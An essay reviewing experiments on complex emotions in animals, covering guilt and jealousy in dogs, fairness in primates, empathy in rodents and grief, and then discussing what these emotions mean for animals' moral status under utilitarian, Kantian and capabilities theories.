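In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz tested the "guilty look" in 14 dogs. Each owner told their dog not to eat a treat, then left the room. Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion* explains that she varied both whether the dog ate the treat and whether the owner scolded it afterwards. Dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, but having eaten the treat did not make them look guiltier.

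Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced*, point out that dogs that had left the treat alone showed a more intense "guilty look" when scolded than dogs that had eaten it. They suggest that the dogs that had eaten the treat expected the scolding and the others didn't. If so, the dogs kept track of what they had done, but used this to predict what their owners would do next.

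Many owners say their dog looks guilty before they have found anything wrong. Horowitz's experiment can't explain this, so Ostojić and colleagues tested 96 dogs in Croatia without any scolding. While the owner was out, either the dog ate the forbidden food or the experimenter took it away. The experimenter then put a new piece in its place for half of the dogs in each group. The owner came back, watched the dog in silence for ten seconds, and guessed whether it had eaten the food. The table shows how many owners thought their dog had eaten it.

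| | Food back in place | Food missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten the food | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter had taken the food | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

Owners suspected 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten the food and 26 of the 48 that hadn't. They did no better than chance in any of the four groups. An earlier study had found that owners could often tell whether their dog had eaten the food, but those owners had already seen how their dog behaved in a practice round and may have based their guesses on that.

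With 48 dogs in each group, the Croatian experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of nearly 30 percentage points or more. The dogs may also have thought they were allowed to eat the food, because the experimenter tapped the floor beside it when a dog was slow to eat. Ostojić and colleagues would like someone to repeat the test with a machine in place of the experimenter.

These results are a strong reason not to treat the guilty look as evidence of guilt. They are much weaker evidence that dogs don't feel guilt, because a dog could feel guilty without showing it in a way that owners recognize. Nobody has yet tested whether a dog makes amends to a victim who doesn't know what the dog did.

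### Jealousy in dogs

Harris and Prouvost filmed 36 small dogs at home while their owners ignored them for a minute at a time. In separate trials, the owners petted and talked sweetly to a stuffed dog that barked, whined and wagged its tail, did the same with a plastic jack-o'-lantern pail, and read aloud from a musical pop-up book. A quarter of the dogs snapped at the stuffed dog, while only one snapped at either of the other objects. The dogs were also more likely to push at their owner or the object, or squeeze between them, when the object was the stuffed dog.

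The dogs interfered less when their owner stroked the pail, which counts against a simple explanation in terms of habit. If dogs interfered only because they had learnt that an owner who is petting something is in the mood to pet, stroking the pail should have had the same effect.

A dog might snap at a strange dog in its living room or want to play with it, whatever its owner was doing. It is also unclear how far the dogs in Harris and Prouvost's study took the toy dog for a real one, though 86% of them sniffed its rear end. *Pet dogs' behavior when the owner and an unfamiliar person attend* adds that Harris and Prouvost mostly counted how many dogs showed each behavior at least once, which reveals little about how strongly the dogs reacted.

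*Dogs Mentally Represent Jealousy-Inducing Social Interactions*, by Amalia Bastos and colleagues, examined whether dogs react to a rival's presence or to their owner's interaction with it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dogs Act Jealously Even When They Don’t See Their Rival*, Bastos said that earlier studies had confused jealousy with play, interest or aggression because they never had the owner and the rival in the same room without interacting. Her team tested 18 dogs, whose owners interacted with a fake dog and a fleece cylinder behind a barrier, out of the dogs' sight. The dogs reacted jealously only when the owner interacted with the fake dog, not when it was merely present. They therefore seem to have worked out what was happening behind the barrier, which suggests that they mentally represented how owner, rival and self were related.

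Researchers can also separate jealousy from interest in other dogs by having a stranger do the petting, which dogs should mind much less if they are protecting a bond. Karl, Anderle and colleagues (2022), in *Pet dogs’ Behavioural Reaction to Their Caregiver’s Interactions with a Third Party*, had either the dog's caregiver or a stranger greet or examine a realistic remote-controlled dog. The results of such tests conflict. Abdai, Laczi and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in *Companion dogs show signs of jealous behaviour toward non-living agents*. They describe one experiment in which dogs blocked their owner's interaction with a fake dog but not a stranger's, and another in which dogs were just as attentive when a stranger handled the fake dog as when their owner did. However, attention is a weak sign of jealousy, while a jealous dog should try to block the interaction.

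Experiments with real dogs avoid the doubts about toys. In *Investigating jealous behaviour in dogs* (Abdai, Baño Terencio and colleagues, 2018), owners ignored their dog while attending to a familiar dog, an unfamiliar dog or an object. The ignored dogs tried harder to separate the pair and get their owner's attention when the rival was a dog rather than an object. The 2025 experiment used another dog from the same household, so the rival was neither new nor an intruder. Dogs interrupted, snapped and vocalized more when their owner attended to the other dog than when the owner read a magazine.

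That experiment also included an object that moved by itself. Some dogs had first watched it obey a person's commands and get petted for it. When their owner interacted with the object, these dogs interrupted at a rate between their rates for the housemate dog and the magazine, with no significant difference from either. Dogs that had only seen it move without responding to anyone interrupted less than they did for the housemate, and about as little as for the magazine. The result is ambiguous, although the paper's title refers to jealousy toward non-living things. Failing to find a difference from the housemate doesn't show that dogs saw the object as a rival. Snapping at the object was more common than snapping at the magazine, but it may just have been interest in a thing that moved.

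Brain scans have so far added little to the evidence on jealousy in dogs. In one study, the amygdala became more active when dogs saw their caregiver feed a fake dog than when the caregiver put the treats in a bucket, but only in dogs that were aggressive towards other dogs. *Neural Responses of Pet Dogs Witnessing Their Caregiver’s Positive Interactions with a Conspecific* objects that aggression has many causes besides jealousy.

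The experiments make it fairly likely that dogs have jealousy as an emotion, whether or not they feel it. The best remaining alternative explanation is that dogs want to join in when their owner and another dog are having a good time. Bastos herself says it is "too early to say whether dogs experience jealousy as we do". The findings undermine the view that jealous behaviour needs a human sense of self, unless dogs have more of one than most sceptics think.

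### Fairness, and disappointment

Inequity aversion is a dislike of getting less than someone else for the same effort. The term also covers a dislike of getting more, but the animal experiments are mostly about getting less. In every culture studied, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else. In Brosnan and de Waal's 2003 experiment, five female capuchin monkeys swapped small stones with a person for food. A monkey that readily swapped for cucumber often refused to do so after its neighbour got a grape.

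As Wynne objected, however, the monkeys refused just as often when nobody got the grape. Fletcher (2008) puts their refusals at 43% of trials when a partner received it. In Brosnan and de Waal's defence, refusals declined during a session when the monkey was alone but rose when it had a partner. That could mean the monkeys soon stopped minding about a grape nobody was eating. But with only five monkeys, the test Brosnan and de Waal used on this pattern could not have given a significant result whatever the monkeys did.

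Dozens of experiments followed, and some found inequity aversion in animals including chimpanzees, crows, rats and dogs. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, reanalysed the original data from 23 of these studies, covering 302 animals from 18 species and 60,430 offers. They included only experiments in which an animal either accepted or refused an offer. Pooling the raw data let them analyse every study in the same way, even where the original researchers had used different statistics.

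Researchers compared two explanations for why animals sometimes refuse food when a partner gets something better. If animals are averse to inequity, they should refuse more often when a partner gets the better food. If they are disappointed, they should refuse more often whenever someone draws their attention to better food, even if it ends up in an empty cage. The animals did refuse more often when better food was shown, but giving it to a partner had no detectable additional effect.

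Their model estimates changes in odds. For example, if an animal would refuse one offer in ten when someone shows it a better food that no partner gets, the estimate for all species implies that it would still refuse one in ten when a partner gets the better food, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. The data therefore rule out a large average effect of unfairness, but not a small one.

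The evidence about any one species is weaker. For capuchins, only three studies with 30 monkeys included the right comparison, and the same animal's refusals would rise to 13%, with an interval from 9% to 20%. Capuchins may therefore have a sense of fairness, but nobody has good grounds for asserting that they do. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?* contrasts their reliable habit of returning favours when they share food with their variable reactions to inequity, which seem to depend partly on minor details of the experiment or of how the monkeys live.

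Ritov and colleagues note that equivalent experiments on people do find an effect of a partner's better treatment beyond disappointment, which suggests that the method can detect inequity aversion. To check that species which had never shown the effect weren't masking it in the others, they separately analysed the species in which it had been reported, and got the same result. Their analysis lacks seven eligible studies whose data they never received, but only one of these had reported inequity aversion.

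Chimpanzees may be disappointed in people and not only in food. In an experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, either a person or a machine handed out the food. Chimpanzees refused food more often when a person handed it out, whether or not another chimpanzee was there to get a better share. They may have been disappointed because they expected the person to treat them better. That would be a kind of complex social emotion, though not the one the researchers set out to test.

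Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, repeated this experiment with six bonobos and found a different pattern. They also ran a simpler exchange of tokens for food and combined the results with older data. Across nine bonobos and 2,027 trials, the odds that a bonobo would swap its token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got something better. Both foods were in view throughout, so the sight of grapes alone can't explain this difference. But every trial involved a partner, so seeing the grapes move towards the other bonobo might have raised expectations.

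The experiment with the machine was meant to test whether the bonobos refused food because of inequity aversion or because they were disappointed in the person handing it out. They refused most often when the machine gave a partner the better food, and less often when it gave the same food to an empty room. Inequity aversion predicts this difference, and disappointment in a person can't explain it. Yet when a person handed out the food, having a partner didn't increase refusals, although it had done so in the simpler experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Each bonobo faced only the person or only the machine, so the machine result, which best supports inequity aversion, depends on three animals. That result justifies testing more bonobos but is only weak evidence that they have a sense of fairness.

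The meta-analysis did not include dogs, because most experiments on them count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reviewed seven publications covering more than 140 dogs. Dogs object to getting nothing while their partner gets something, but not to getting a worse reward than their partner. This is some evidence that dogs compare themselves with others, though much more crudely than the capuchins were supposed to.

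### Empathy in rodents, dogs and ravens

"Empathy" covers several abilities, and the simplest is emotional contagion. *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!*, a 2025 review, describes it as an automatic match between the inner states of two animals, and cites signs of it in dogs that hear emotional human voices or watch their owner in a stressful situation. A human example is one baby's crying making another baby cry. Concern for another requires more, because the animal has to respond to the other's trouble and not just share its mood.

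In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena where its cage-mate was shut in a narrow plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing the door. Of 30 rats tested over 12 days, 23 learnt to do so, compared with 5 of 40 rats whose tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both about equally quickly, and usually left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

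Rats like company, so perhaps they opened the door to get it. Bartal and her colleagues had tried to rule this out by having the door release the captive into a separate area, and the free rats kept opening it. But these rats had already learnt to open the door when doing so brought company, and might have continued out of habit. Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats which started with the separate area did not learn to open the door in the same way, which is a serious problem for the original interpretation.

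Other experiments suggest that a companion's distress affects whether rats help it. In a 2015 study by Nobuya Sato and colleagues, rats learnt to open a door for a cage-mate stuck in a pool of water, which rats dislike. They rarely opened it when the pool was dry, though doing so would have brought them just as much company. Another possible explanation is that a distressed rat is unpleasant to be near and the helper wants to put a stop to that, just as Sober's chimpanzee feeds the loser of a fight to quiet its screams. A more informative experiment would let a rat either free its companion or walk away to where it could no longer see, hear or smell it. A rat that only wanted relief should often walk away.

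Prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs, provide the best evidence of consolation. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents* (2016), James Burkett and colleagues, including de Waal, separated pairs of voles and gave one of each pair mild electric shocks out of the other's sight. When they reunited the pair, the unharmed vole groomed its companion more than it did after a separation without shocks. It also became anxious, and its stress hormones rose to match its companion's. Prairie voles gave this extra grooming to mates and familiar companions but not to strangers, and the closely related meadow vole, which doesn't form pairs, didn't do it.

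When Burkett and colleagues then blocked the action of the hormone oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that is active in people who see others in pain, the extra grooming disappeared. This links the behaviour to a mechanism involved in social bonds, and it counts against the idea that voles groom whatever smells of fear, since strangers smell of fear too. The grooming could still be a way for the anxious vole to calm itself. Researchers could test this by offering it something else to groom, or by measuring which of the two voles calms down more. But the result is good evidence that voles have an emotion directed at a particular companion in trouble, even if it is less than human sympathy.

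Researchers usually can't shock larger animals, so they wait for fights. Amici, Liebal and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in post-conflict behaviour in wolves and dog-admixed wolves*, watched 20 captive wolves and 13 wolves with some dog ancestry for two minutes after each aggressive incident, and again during matched periods without one. The matched periods are essential because wolves that nuzzle each other all day will also nuzzle the victim of a fight. Even with this comparison, a friendly approach might console the victim or protect the approaching wolf from being attacked next. To distinguish between these, researchers have to look at whether the victim calms down and which wolves approach.

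*Dogs distinguish authentic human emotions without being empathic* describes an experiment in which researchers made dog owners feel genuinely sad, happy or neutral without telling them what the study was about. Dogs spent more time in their owner's half of the room when the owner was sad than when the owner was neutral, but they didn't approach or touch their owners more. The dogs could tell that something was different, but that doesn't show they wanted to help. The experiment wasn't designed to test empathy directly, and staying near a sad owner might be a dog's way of offering company.

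### What the judgement-bias test can detect

Many of these experiments would be more convincing if researchers could tell whether an animal was in a good or bad state. Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl introduced the judgement-bias test for this purpose in 2004. It relies on the tendency of anxious or depressed people to interpret ambiguous events pessimistically. An anxious person, for example, is more likely to attribute a noise at night to burglars than to the cat.

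Harding and her colleagues taught rats to press a lever after one tone to get food, and not to press it after another tone to avoid an unpleasant noise. They then played tones in between the two. A rat that presses the lever after an in-between tone is treating it as a signal for food. Rats whose housing had been disrupted unpredictably were slower and less likely to press than rats in stable housing, as one would expect if they were in a worse mood.

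The test can help distinguish pessimism from loss of appetite. An animal that has lost its appetite should also respond less to the tone it knows means food, while a pessimistic animal should differ mainly on the ambiguous tones. These tones also need to stay ambiguous. If they never produce food, animals soon learn this and stop pressing, whatever their mood. Since 2004, researchers have used versions of the test on many species, from sheep to honeybees. A 2020 meta-analysis by Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues covered 22 species and found that animals in better conditions respond more optimistically on average, but that the effect is small and varies a great deal.

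Kret and colleagues mention a study that used the test to look for emotional contagion in ravens. One raven watched another react to a person who had taken away the better of two foods, but the observer could not see the food. The observer then became more pessimistic about an ambiguous cue. Merely copying the other bird's movements would not explain why its judgement about something else changed, so this is better evidence that the mood itself had spread, though it came from a handful of birds.

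The main limitation of the judgement-bias test for complex emotions is that it measures whether a state is good or bad, not which state it is. A dog that became pessimistic after its owner petted a rival could be jealous, frustrated or bored. To link the pessimism to jealousy, researchers would have to check whether the dog becomes as pessimistic when a stranger pets the rival, or when its owner ignores it to read. The test also can't establish that the animal feels anything, because an unfelt state might bias its decisions in the same way. But combined with a good behavioural experiment, it could show whether the animal's state is good or bad, which most of the studies don't. For example, nobody has shown that Steiner and Redish's rats were in a worse state after a mistake than after bad luck, and a judgement-bias test might do so.

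### Grief for the dead

In the summer of 2018, a killer whale known as Tahlequah carried her dead newborn calf for 17 days off Washington State and British Columbia. In January 2025 she lost another calf, and she carried it for at least 11 days. In *Why do some primate mothers carry their infant's corpse?* (2021), Elisa Fernández-Fueyo and colleagues collected 409 reports of how mothers from 50 primate species reacted to the death of an infant. In 80% of the species, at least some mothers carried the body.

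Carrying a dead infant makes it harder for a mother to feed and keep up with the group, so something must be motivating her. She may be grieving, or she may not know that the infant is dead. Sick infants can go limp and recover, and a mother who gave up too early would lose a living child. The hormones that make a new mother hold her baby may also keep acting after it dies. Fernández-Fueyo and colleagues found that mothers carried dead infants for longer when the infants had died young. Either hormones or grief over a very dependent infant would explain this.

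The philosopher Susana Monsó thinks that research on how animals react to death has focused too much on grief. In *Playing Possum* (2024), she separates grieving from understanding death. On her account, to have a minimal concept of death, an animal needs to grasp only that a dead individual no longer does what living ones do, and that this won't change. A predator could understand this about its prey without feeling sorrow. Grief is mainly a sign of a strong bond with the lost individual, so a mother might grieve even if she didn't understand death.

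This makes animal grief easier to accept in one way, because a whale doesn't need to know what death is to grieve. But it leaves open how grief differs from separation distress, which a puppy shows when its mother leaves for an hour. A widow's grief seems to involve registering that her husband won't come back. If animal grief requires something similar, showing that animals are upset when a companion disappears isn't enough to establish it.

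Some of the better evidence for grief comes from wild chacma baboons in Botswana. In 2006, Anne Engh and colleagues reported that females' stress hormones rose in the month after they lost a close relative to a predator. Other females in the troop showed no such rise, so fear of the predator can't be the whole explanation. The bereaved females also groomed more companions than before. The loss of a particular individual evidently affected them, and they seem to have been seeking new bonds. But a female who loses her main grooming partner also loses support, which may be stressful whether or not she misses the individual.

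Data on pets are more plentiful but less reliable. In a 2022 survey by Stefania Uccheddu and colleagues of 426 Italian dog owners who had lost one of their dogs, 86% said that the surviving dog had changed for the worse, for example by playing or eating less. The owners were usually grieving, so they may have projected their grief onto the dog, or the dog may have been reacting to them.

Researchers can't ethically kill an animal's companion to study its reaction, but zoos regularly move animals. Researchers could compare how an animal responds when a companion dies in front of it, moves to another zoo, or leaves for a week and returns. The same initial reaction to all three would suggest separation distress. A reaction that lasts much longer after losing a close companion than after losing an equally useful but less close one would be better evidence of grief. It would also help to see whether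 animals stop searching for a companion whose body they have seen but keep searching for one that has vanished.

### How the cases compare

The results differ a good deal between emotions, and sometimes between species for the same emotion.

| Emotion and species | Best rival explanation | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Jealousy in dogs | Wanting to join in with the owner and the other dog | Jealousy, moderately |
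| Consolation in prairie voles | Grooming to calm oneself | Concern for a companion, moderately |
| Regret in rats | A restless or distracted state that caused the mistake | Regret, slightly |
| Helping in rats | Wanting company, or wanting the distress to stop | Neither side clearly |
| Fairness in bonobos | Raised expectations, and chance in a tiny sample | Neither side clearly |
| Fairness in capuchins and chimpanzees | Disappointment at missing a better food | Disappointment |
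| The guilty look in dogs | Fear of a scolding | Fear |
| Guilt itself, in any species | Fear of punishment | No discriminating test yet |
| Grief in primates and whales | Separation distress, or failing to notice the death | No discriminating test yet |

These judgements are about emotions, and none of the experiments shows what an animal feels.

The failures are a problem for anyone who presumes that animals have complex emotions until someone shows otherwise. The guilty look and the angry capuchin, taken as signs of guilt and a sense of fairness, were among the most persuasive examples, but in both cases a simpler emotion turned out to explain the behaviour at least as well. Someone could keep the presumption by saying that the tests were too crude, but it would have lost its main support.

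The positive findings count equally against blanket denial. Someone who ruled out jealousy in dogs on the grounds that it needs a human kind of self-awareness would not have predicted that dogs react to a rival they can't see, or that a rat looks back at the food it should have waited for. A sceptic can still offer other explanations, but they have to be specific, and they make testable predictions of their own.

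The evidence for an emotion isn't always stronger in species more closely related to us. The evidence for consolation in voles is stronger than the evidence for a sense of fairness in chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are much closer to us. This may only reflect which experiments people have been able to run, since researchers can't block oxytocin in a chimpanzee's brain. But it means that a species' kinship with us can't substitute for a test of the particular emotion. A result about one emotion is also a poor guide to another, even in the same animal, since dogs probably get jealous but their guilty look is still most likely fear.

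## Does moral status depend on having complex emotions?

Arguments about whether cows grieve or dogs feel guilty are often also about how we should treat them. People who think cows grieve tend to see this as a reason to treat them better, and doubters can seem to be saying that cows don't matter. But a dog that never feels guilty can still be terrified of a scolding, and its terror seems a good enough reason not to scold it.

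### Why feeling good or bad may be enough

Birch makes the same point about a much more extreme case. Suppose Barrett's theory is true and dogs have neither guilt nor fear because they lack the concepts. Birch argues that they would still have morally significant interests, provided they had valenced experiences, which feel good or bad. A dog with a broken leg could feel terrible even if its state didn't count as an emotion. This is hard to imagine, because when we try to imagine feeling bad without applying any concept, we end up applying the concept of feeling bad. But we can't imagine what it is like to navigate by echoes either, and that is no reason to think that bats experience nothing.

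Birch shows that three quite different moral theories lead to this conclusion. The simplest is hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the morality of an action depends on how much pleasure and pain it produces. On this view, any experience that feels bad is a kind of pain, whoever has it and whatever we call it.

In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2012) argues that Immanuel Kant's own reasoning gives animals moral standing, although Kant thought they were mere things for people to use. When a hungry woman decides to have lunch, she treats it as worth having and expects others not to stop her without a good reason. Since the lunch is good only for her, she must be assuming that she matters, or in Kant's terms, that she is an end in itself. Everyone else makes the same assumption about themselves, and she has no grounds for accepting it only in her own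 case. Kant thought that only rational beings had this standing, because only they can make choices that bind themselves and others. Korsgaard replies that the woman must think lunch is good before she chooses it, so her choice can't be what makes it good. Lunch has value because she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad, which is also true of a cow.

Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, objects that a rational being can value itself as a creature with feelings, but doesn't have to. A strict Kantian could value food and freedom from pain only because they keep her able to reason. This is a good objection to treating Korsgaard's argument as a proof. But nearly everyone thinks their own pain is bad because it hurts, not just because it interferes with thinking. Anyone who believes that will find it hard to explain why a cow's pain isn't bad for the same reason.

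Martha Nussbaum thinks justice requires us to help other creatures flourish in their own way and not to thwart them wrongfully. A gardener who builds a shed over a seedling thwarts it but doesn't wrong it, because the seedling feels nothing. Nussbaum's theory covers sentient animals capable of "significant striving". Her definition of this phrase, which the Chicago Review of Books (2023) quotes, includes perceiving things as helpful or harmful and having attitudes such as pleasure and pain. A cow could meet this definition even if it couldn't grieve.

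The agreement between these theories is less impressive than it looks, because all three come from people who defend animals. Korsgaard (2022) remarks in *Précis of fellow creatures* that people who think our current treatment of animals is justified tend not to write about it.

Birch's argument also depends on animals having valenced experiences. He accepts that someone could combine Barrett's theory with a demanding theory of consciousness, such as one that requires higher-order thoughts. Together they might rule out even raw pain in many species, which would then have no moral status on any of the three theories. But that result would come from the theory of consciousness, not from Barrett's theory. Doubts about sentience therefore weaken the case for an animal's moral status much more than doubts about complex emotions do. If a dog is jealous but doesn't feel it, its jealousy gives it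 no moral status on these theories. Painful grief would be enough for moral status, but so would a simpler pain such as a toothache.

Birch argues that richness covers several things, so raw experiences don't necessarily matter less than full emotions because they are less rich in one way. People may sort their emotions more finely than dogs do. But an animal that can't sort its feelings at all might still notice when they get slightly worse, have several at once, or have them very intensely. Intensity probably matters most to a utilitarian, and scientists don't agree on how to measure it in other species.

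### Agency and species

Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that "full moral status" brings the strongest protection, so that nobody may kill a being who has it, even to save several others. On one family of views, full status requires rational or moral agency. Persons can decide how to live, respect one another's rights and hold one another to account, and a creature that can do none of this isn't a full member of the moral community. An intelligent Martian would qualify, so this view doesn't favour humans as such.

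Kant held a strict version, on which a man who shoots his old dog because it can no longer work does the dog no wrong. He only damages his own humanity, and may become harder towards people. Birch objects that our duties would then depend on a fact about psychology, since someone with no empathy to lose could torture a dog without violating any duty. Milder versions avoid this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theories on which sentience is enough reason not to harm animals directly, but animals lack a fuller status because they can't respect the rights of others in return.

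Complex emotions could matter a good deal on some views of moral status. Agnieszka Jaworska proposes that being able to care about something, not just want it, is enough for full moral status. Wrage (2022), in *Caring animals and care ethics*, argues that empathic care is the source of human morality, and that some animals behave morally because they have it too. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, treats moral agency as a matter of degree. If they are right, a vole that grooms its frightened mate might have a little of what full status requires. Even without that, the vole would have some moral status if it could suffer.

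Other philosophers think that being human matters in itself. Bernard Williams defended this view in a lecture, and the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes his summary of it. He said that many people regard humanity as "an ethical idea", and that critics who compare this attitude to racism are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. His point seems to be that people may care more about one another without first showing that humans matter more to the universe. Korsgaard agrees that humans can't be ranked above other animals from a neutral point of view, but concludes that what is good for animals has the same claim on us.

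Critics reply that species is a matter of luck, "no more morally interesting than being born in Malaysia or Canada", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Williams's view is more plausible as a defence of loyalty than as an account of who has moral status. Parents may put their own children first, but they usually still think other people's children matter. Complex emotions would also make little difference on Williams's view, because a gorilla that felt guilt and grief still wouldn't be human.

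### Humans who lack the capacity

Infants can't yet reason about how to live, and some people with severe cognitive impairments never will be able to. If full moral status required rational agency, neither group would have full moral status. Most people find that unacceptable, and many philosophers conclude that the requirement is wrong. The same argument works against making complex emotions a condition of moral status, since a newborn almost certainly feels no guilt or regret, yet anyone who hurts it for fun wrongs it.

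In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, Figdor calls it special pleading to count a lack of complex emotions against the moral status of other animals but not against that of humans who also lack them.

The main reply is that moral status depends on the kind of being one is, not on what one can do at the moment. Korsgaard criticizes the argument along these lines, although she agrees that animals have moral standing. She says that an infant is a being at a certain stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and that an adult who has lost the ability to reason is still a being who *should* function rationally. Someone who wants to reserve full moral status for humans could add that belonging to a rational kind confers it.

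But it isn't clear why an individual should get its status from abilities that only other members of its kind have. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines scientists giving some chimpanzees much greater intelligence. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber the rest, rationality would become normal for chimpanzees, and on this view an ordinary chimpanzee would gain a higher status without having changed.

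Even if the reply works, it explains only why a baby has a higher status than a dog. Stepping on a baby's hand is wrong partly because it hurts, and that is also a reason not to step on a dog's paw. The argument from humans who lack a capacity is therefore strong against people who think animals have no moral status, and weaker against those who think animals have less than humans do. According to Figdor, most philosophers and most other people hold the second view.

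### What complex emotions can still change

If an animal has moral status, its interests count, but its emotions partly determine what those interests are. Separation can distress only an animal that forms attachments, and a bare pen is dull only for an animal that gets bored. An animal that can't grieve may still miss a dead companion's warmth or protection. Nussbaum lists emotions, play and affiliation among the capabilities an animal needs to flourish. On her view, keeping a sociable animal alone could harm it even if it seemed calm.

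Emotions may also affect how bad a harm is. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* separates an animal's moral status from its capacity for welfare, which may vary with its emotional abilities. But more complex emotions don't always mean more suffering. A child in hospital may dread an operation for days, but she can also take comfort in knowing her mother will be back at six. A dog left at a kennel may have neither the dread nor the comfort.

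Good care also depends on what an animal is feeling. Birch points out that what relieves fear won't necessarily relieve boredom or pain. An owner who takes a dog's guilty look for guilt may think the dog has understood a scolding that only frightened it. However, carers can often look after an animal well without identifying the emotion. Birch mentions a mainstream position in animal welfare science, which is to judge welfare by an animal's health and preferences. If a cow repeatedly pushes through a heavy gate to reach her calf, we know she wants to be with it, even if we can't tell which emotion drives her.

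Complex emotions bear less directly on whether death harms an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a seal that a hungry family in the far north kills suddenly and painlessly. The seal had an interest in not suffering, but it may have had no desires about its future for death to frustrate, whereas people usually have many. Grief and regret are about the past, so an animal could feel both without making plans. They would be at most indirect evidence that it had the future-directed desires that make death worse. Korsgaard doesn't think an animal needs such desires for death to harm it. In her view, a creature's good is to function well, which is essentially the same as its life, so life itself is good for it. On either view, killing an animal whose companions grieve also harms the companions.

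### A cow and her calf

Suppose a farmer takes a calf from its mother a day after birth to sell her milk. Assume first that both animals feel only distress. The cow calls and paces for three days and then settles, and the calf calms down once it has company.

The farmer has made two creatures feel bad, so on all three of Birch's theories he needs a good reason. A utilitarian would compare their distress with the benefits of the milk. Korsgaard doesn't allow adding up benefits across creatures, so she wouldn't accept that slightly cheaper milk for thousands of people could outweigh the cow's distress. If the farmer goes ahead, he should do whatever shortens the distress, such as separating the pair gradually or giving the cow another calf to look after.

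Now assume that the cow grieves. She remembers this particular calf, notices that it is gone, and goes on feeling the loss after she has stopped calling. Another calf may not console her, and her calm on the fourth day no longer shows that the harm is over. If the farmer takes a calf from her every year, she suffers a new loss each time. He therefore has a much stronger reason to leave the pair together.

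Suppose, using invented numbers, that the distress amounts to six units of bad feeling a day for three days, or 18 in total. If grief then adds two units a day for 60 days, the total is 138, more than seven times as much. But if the grief lasts only three more days, the total is 24. A utilitarian counts only how intense the bad feeling is and how long it lasts, so a cow whose distress lasted two months would be as badly off as one that grieved, even if she had forgotten what upset her.

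The case for sparing the calf changes less, because a day-old calf is unlikely to grieve even if its mother does. That case depends on the calf's distress and on what it loses by growing up without her. Korsgaard thinks a creature's good is functioning well rather than pleasure, so in her view that loss could be a harm even if the calf were soon content.

### Which moral claims need complex emotions?

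If sentience is enough for moral status, the farmer can wrong the cow whether or not she grieves, and he needs a good reason to cause her distress. Evidence that cows feel pain would support both claims more directly than evidence that they grieve. But anyone who says the farmer has bereaved her needs evidence of grief, and so does anyone who objects to a gentle separation because she will mourn long after she seems calm. If Jaworska is right about caring, the claim that some animals deserve the same protection as people might also depend on complex emotions.

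Someone who defends cows by saying they grieve has therefore taken on a harder task than necessary. If a sceptic shows that cows don't grieve, it follows only that they can't suffer one kind of harm.

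## Who must prove what when moral status is uncertain?

A farmer who takes a calf from its mother can't wait until scientists agree whether cows grieve. If he carries on as usual, he is treating the cow as if she won't grieve, whether or not he believes it. So he needs to know how strong the evidence should be before he changes what he does.

### Inductive risk

Anyone who accepts or rejects an uncertain claim risks being wrong, which philosophers of science call inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence scientists need before they accept a claim.

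Birch (2017), in *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, applies this idea to scientists who advise governments on animal welfare. In 2005 a panel of such scientists recommended that the EU extend its rules on animal experiments beyond vertebrates to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The panel knew that its answer might affect whether researchers could legally cut off an octopus's limbs without anaesthetic. The EU's 2010 directive included octopuses but left out crabs. Birch thinks advisers whose findings will shape the law should not make avoiding false positives their priority. He takes no position on whether researchers should do so when nobody will act on their findings.

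In 1956 Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists usually can't foresee what people will do with their results, and that even if they could, voters and lawmakers should decide which mistakes are worse. Birch replies that an adviser on a particular law can often foresee the consequences quite well, and that somebody has to speak for animals because they can't speak for themselves. He wants advisers to count only the effects on animals. Industries already press their interests on governments, as Britain's bioscience sector did when it lobbied to keep crabs out of the directive, so an adviser who also allowed for those interests would count them twice. This division of labour makes sense, but the adviser's conclusion is then only one side of the case, and lawmakers still have to weigh it against what people would lose.

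### Pain, puzzles and guilt

Birch proposes that advisers should affirm that a species feels pain whenever there is credible scientific evidence for it, even if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, the animals might learn to give themselves painkillers or avoid places where something hurt them. Animals may suffer badly if advisers wrongly deny their pain, whereas wrongly affirming it means some animals will get anaesthetics they don't need, which does them little harm.

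Birch opposes extending this rule to every mental state, which would reverse Morgan's Canon. His reason is a 2004 study in which Kristin Hagen and Donald Broom taught cows to press a button that opened a gate to food. The cows' heart rates rose when they first solved the problem or got faster at it, but not before they had solved it or after they had mastered it. Perhaps the cows noticed that they had learnt something and enjoyed it. If so, farms could relieve their boredom with puzzles. But the cows' hearts might also have raced from frustration, and the study included only a few cows. If farms installed puzzles too soon, some cows might find them stressful, and the money might have done more good elsewhere. So Birch would require better evidence for enjoyment of puzzles than for pain.

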